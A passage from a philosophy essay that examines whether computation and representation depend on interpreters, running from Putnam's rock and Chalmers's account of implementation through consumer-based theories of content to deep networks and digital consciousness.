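3. Define a physical state *a*, which the rock is in whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7. Define another, *b*, for s2, s4 and s6.
4. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine should.

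The same method works for any automaton without inputs, however complicated. So if running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the basis of a theory of the mind.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

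### What a real implementation requires

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only a record of one run. An object implements a machine only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state other than *a* or *b*. The machine may also have rules for states that it doesn't enter on this run, such as "C is followed by D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to C.

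Chalmers went on to show that this reply, the one people usually remember, is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each new setting of the dial gives a new sequence of physical states, which we can assign to states of the automaton that have not yet been matched. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Many ordinary objects probably qualify, since even marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Chalmers took this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow fixed sequences of states.

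A similar trick works even for machines that take inputs and can therefore branch. A device that records all its inputs is in a different state after every possible history, so we can again label its states as we like. By this standard, a machine that always outputs zero, if given a dial and a record of its inputs, also implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

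Chalmers therefore required the states to have parts, like the cells in a computer's memory. Each part must occupy its own region of the object, and the parts must change as the program specifies for every combination of their values. An arbitrary labelling could meet this condition only if each part stored the previous contents of all the parts. With three parts, each would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large, which is impossible for a rock or wall. Sutter and colleagues' proof that an unrestricted map fits any algorithm to almost any network depends on a similar freedom in labelling.

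The rule about separate regions also bears on the older dispute about constituents. Under it, John and Mary could count as two parts of the state in Smolensky's separate grid, but not in the mixed one. Chalmers suspected that his rule was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory stores a variable's value wherever there is free space. But he could not simply drop it, because the tricks with labels would work again without some requirement of independence.

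Searle had already granted that a tighter definition, with causal relations between the states of a program, would probably exclude the wall, but he thought there was a deeper problem. We might discover chair-shaped objects in nature, but we couldn't discover that they were functioning as chairs unless somebody used them that way. Similarly, he argued, a pattern of physical events is a computation only for someone who treats it as one.

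Chalmers answered that whether an object fits a program is an objective question, so the wall isn't running WordStar, whatever anyone thinks. He accepted that most objects fit several descriptions and that an observer can choose among them. This seems to give the observer only modest freedom, but Shagrir has argued that a single system may implement several automata at once, which raises the question of which one matters for its mind.

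### One gate, two functions

The smallest example is a logic gate, an electronic component that combines two inputs into one output. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a gate whose output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The last two columns give the same voltages under two ways of reading them:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
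|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) on the first reading and OR (1 if at least one input is 1) on the second. The counterfactual test doesn't rule out either reading, because the gate would make the right transitions for both functions in every circumstance.

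The voltages exclude some readings. No matter how we label the three wires, one row of the table has a different output from the other three. Exclusive-or gives two 0s and two 1s, so no choice of labels makes this gate compute it.

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, connects a similar gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so with the gate in the table, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sensors. In another, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so pressure on either sensor is enough. We would naturally explain the first arm's behaviour by AND and the second's by OR, although the gate is the same.

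Something outside the gate must make the difference. Shagrir thinks it is content, because high voltage represents pressure in the first arrangement and low voltage does in the second. Egan disagrees in the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She thinks the outside facts are ordinary causal ones about which voltages reach the gate and what then happens to the arm, and that they leave nothing for facts about representation to settle. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf instead appeal, where necessary, to the function that a system has in its wider surroundings.

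The choice between the words "AND" and "OR" may matter less than this debate suggests. An arm that moves only if sensors A and B are pressed also stays still if A or B is unpressed. These two descriptions state the same fact, so even with a full account of the sensors, gate and arm, we could use either word.

The connections determine which voltage corresponds to pressure. Suppose a fault keeps one sensor's voltage high. In the first arrangement, the arm will sometimes move when nothing is touching that sensor. In the second, it won't respond to pressure there. Relabeling the voltages can't turn one failure into the other. So the rest of the system can help determine what a high voltage represents, even if it doesn't determine what to call the gate.

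### Who reads the reader

Appealing to the arm might seem only to postpone the problem. Shagrir notes that one can extend the indeterminacy from the gate to the entire system, and then the arm's states need interpreting too. Searle made a similar objection to theories of the brain. Marr's theory of vision ends with a three-dimensional description of the scene, and Searle asked who is supposed to read it. If a little person in the head reads it, the theory explains vision by assuming someone who can already see.

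Dennett's standard answer was to replace the little person with a team of less intelligent ones, and to keep dividing the work until each job is simple enough for a machine. For example, a computer may multiply six by eight through repeated addition, convert the numbers to binary to add them, and do the binary arithmetic by changing 0s to 1s. Searle replied that somebody still has to treat the physical states at the lowest level as 0s and 1s.

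This is a good objection to theories in which an inner reader has to understand a code, but it is much weaker against Millikan's theory, in which consumers only have to respond. The arm's motor can respond to 5 volts without knowing that they mean pressure, just as a frog's tongue can respond to a burst of spikes without knowing that it means food. The motor doesn't take the voltage to mean anything, and Millikan's theory doesn't require it to.

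But something must then distinguish using a representation from merely being affected by a cause. Searle points out that a nail doesn't compute how far to go into a board, although the distance depends on the hammer's force and the density of the wood. If the nail goes in too far, the carpenter may have made a mistake, but the nail hasn't. A theory of consumers has to explain why a frog is different from a nail, and theories of function are mainly attempts to do that.

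### Three views of the consumer's role

On the first view, representation depends on a consumer but not on anyone's interpretation. Similarly, whether an amount of chocolate is poisonous depends on whether a dog or a person eats it, but not on what anyone thinks. Millikan and Shea treat representation this way because selection and learning gave consumers their functions independently of any theorist's interpretation.

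Rosa Cao again defended the need for a consumer in "Putting Representations to Use" (2022). Campero and colleagues summarise the view as saying that representation necessarily depends on some downstream user with a practical purpose. In a talk from the same year, *What are representations for?*, Cao asked why anyone needs the concept of representation, since one could describe a brain entirely in terms of spikes going in and out. One possible answer was that representation connects facts about wiring to facts about behaviour. Another, closer to Egan's view, was that it is only a convenient shorthand for complicated physical states.

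Searle's case against computation relied on a contrast with hearts, which he said pump blood intrinsically. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that functions depend on observers too. On this view, hearts cause blood to move, but we call this their function only because we value survival. Millikan can answer that her definition appeals only to history, which would be the same if nobody had ever valued anything. The harder problem for her is that the same history supports several functions, as the debate about frogs shows. A theorist also has to choose which consumer to ask about, as with Cummins's interpreter and chess player, but the answer for a given consumer is not a matter of choice.

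Egan thinks representational vehicles are as real as genes, because they are physical structures that scientists group by what they cause. But she calls their content a gloss, an interpretation that theorists add to connect the theory with the ability they want to explain. Someone studying a frog's place in its pond will probably say that the frog's state represents a fly, while someone studying how its visual system works might prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks neither is wrong, and that the search for a natural relation that picks one has failed.

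She also argues that such content plays no part in the explanation. The core theory specifies a mathematical function, the steps that compute it, and the conditions in the world that normally accompany each internal state. These are enough to explain why the animal succeeds or fails. But not every gloss is acceptable. Nobody could justify saying that a frog's state represents share prices, because it doesn't track them.

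In his reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea reports that Egan makes two related charges against his theory: that it contains a pragmatic element he has not recognised, and that it leaves content with nothing to explain. A frog that fills its stomach with plastic pellets will starve whatever a theorist's purposes are. Egan can accept this, because her core theory covers such failures. But she and Shea disagree about whether the frog's state was also false, independently of anyone's reasons for studying it.

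Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with what they take to be its content, such as the direction of moving dots. If their choice of content depends on their purposes, their choice of vehicle may too. In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to start from such a variable. In her earlier paper, she had already described content as a placeholder that guides the search for mechanisms. This answers part of the objection, because content can help researchers find a mechanism without being part of it. But decoders for "black" and "mine" picked out different patterns in the same Othello network, so a researcher's first guess about content can affect which vehicle they find.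 Researchers then need to intervene on the patterns to show which one affects the network's moves.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett observed that we often predict what something will do by working out what it ought to do, given the beliefs and goals it ought to have. Someone playing against a chess computer assumes it will protect its queen, because predicting its next move from its circuits would be hopeless. In Dennett's view, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

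He denied that this makes beliefs imaginary. Martians who could predict every movement of every particle on Earth could foresee the exact sounds a stockbroker will make when ordering shares. But if they didn't realise that an email or different wording would have had the same effect on the market, they would be missing a real pattern that existed before anyone used it to make predictions.

But Dennett thought there may be no fact that decides between two good interpretations. He described a drinks machine that was built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and metal. Accepting this coin would be a mistake in New York, but it becomes the machine's function in Panama. Dennett thought there need be no exact moment when the meaning of the machine's internal state changes, and he thought the same about brain states.

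For this question, the main weakness of this approach is that it applies most naturally to whole systems. For example, we cannot use it to distinguish a calculator that looks up stored sums from one with arithmetic built into its circuits, because that requires looking inside them.

The views differ most clearly over a world with frogs but no scientists. Millikan and Shea would say that the frogs' states have content. Egan would say that the states exist and work just as they do in our world, but have no content because nobody has assigned them any. Dennett would say that the patterns that make an interpretation successful exist, but nobody is there to use them. Millikan and Shea's answer seems to explain error best, though the disputes about what frogs represent suggest that the content may often be less definite than a single English word.

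### Representing for scientists

Many neural networks do have interpreters outside them. Suppose meteorologists train one to predict rainfall from satellite pictures. Its early layers may detect a bank of cloud, and later layers may use this to produce the forecast. The bank of cloud is then represented for the later layers, even if no meteorologist knows it. But an output of 12 means 12 millimetres only because the meteorologists chose that unit. A colleague who reads it as inches will expect far too much rain, but nothing inside the network changes.

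Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns against confusing two notions of representation. On the functional notion, an inner state represents because of what it does in the system. The relational notion concerns how a scientific model stands for its target. Duede argues that a trained network as a whole represents its target in the relational sense, since people interpret its inputs and outputs as quantities such as height or weight. However, he sees no general reason to think that its inner units correspond to separate features of the target, as nearly every term in a simple regression equation does. He compares networks to highly idealised models, such as those that treat a flowing liquid as particles hopping around a grid.

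The Othello experiments show that some networks have more detailed correspondences, at least for a small artificial world. But these correspondences don't make the network a scientific model of Othello. It would be one only if somebody used it to learn about the game.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is stricter than Duede. On substantive accounts of scientific representation, scientists establish what a model stands for by interpreting it, and Kieval argues that they don't do this when they apply a generic network with few theoretical constraints. On less demanding accounts, it is enough that people can draw conclusions about the target from the model. Generic networks do better by this standard, but Kieval thinks that counting them as representations risks making the standard trivial. He proposes building theory into the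 network's design. For example, the designers of a network that predicts the flow of water might prevent it from predicting that water appears from nowhere. This constraint helps specify what the network is a model of.

Scientific representation involves interpretation because its consumers are people who interpret it. It doesn't follow that a network's later layers interpret its earlier ones, or that a scientist must interpret the earlier layers for the later ones.

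### Consumers and consciousness

Some theories of consciousness rely on representation. One holds, roughly, that being in pain is being in a state that represents damage to the body in a certain way. Campero and colleagues, who sort fourteen challenges to digital consciousness without taking a side, point out a difficulty for such theories. If a state represents something only for a downstream user, then whether a system is in pain also seems to depend on a user. Yet experience seems to belong to the system that has it, no matter who or what else uses its states.

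A defender of the theory can say that the consumer is inside the system. A signal from an injured foot affects memory, attention and movement, and these processes need no outside interpreter. The theory then has to include these processes in what makes the state conscious. On Egan's view, however, content depends on a theorist's purposes. If pain depends on content, it would then depend on a theorist's purposes too, which is absurd. Someone who holds Egan's view would have to base the theory on vehicles and their causal roles instead.

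Requiring consumers also creates problems. On a historical theory of function, Swampman's consumers have no functions, so he would feel nothing when he stubbed his toe. A theory based on present abilities avoids this, but it makes consciousness depend on what a consumer would do. Many philosophers think that what someone feels now can depend only on what is happening now. If a surgeon blocked a connection in your brain that was not going to carry any signals for the next minute, it is hard to believe that this could change how you felt during that minute.

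Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, used this intuition against Chalmers. Even if a rock doesn't implement a program, over a limited period it goes through a sequence of states that matches one run of the program. If only actual events matter for experience, the difference between the rock and the computer seems to disappear. Chalmers holds that a system that could follow only one path would be like a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life, neither of which has a mind. Campero and colleagues add that inactivity can matter. A zero in a network's activations carries information because it could have been another number. This explains how a silent unit can contribute to a computation without explaining why it should contribute to an experience.

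Whether digital systems have the right consumers depends on what the theory requires of a consumer. If a later process only has to use an earlier state, almost any program with two steps qualifies. Cao's earlier conditions, that a consumer must be flexible and able to obtain rewards from its surroundings, are harder to meet. A network that labels photographs would probably fail them. An agent that repairs programs and changes its approach when a test fails is a better candidate, although it is unclear whether a working program is a reward for the agent or only for the people who asked for it. Campero and colleagues class the problem as a practical challenge, one that could make digital consciousness unlikely but would not show that it is impossible.
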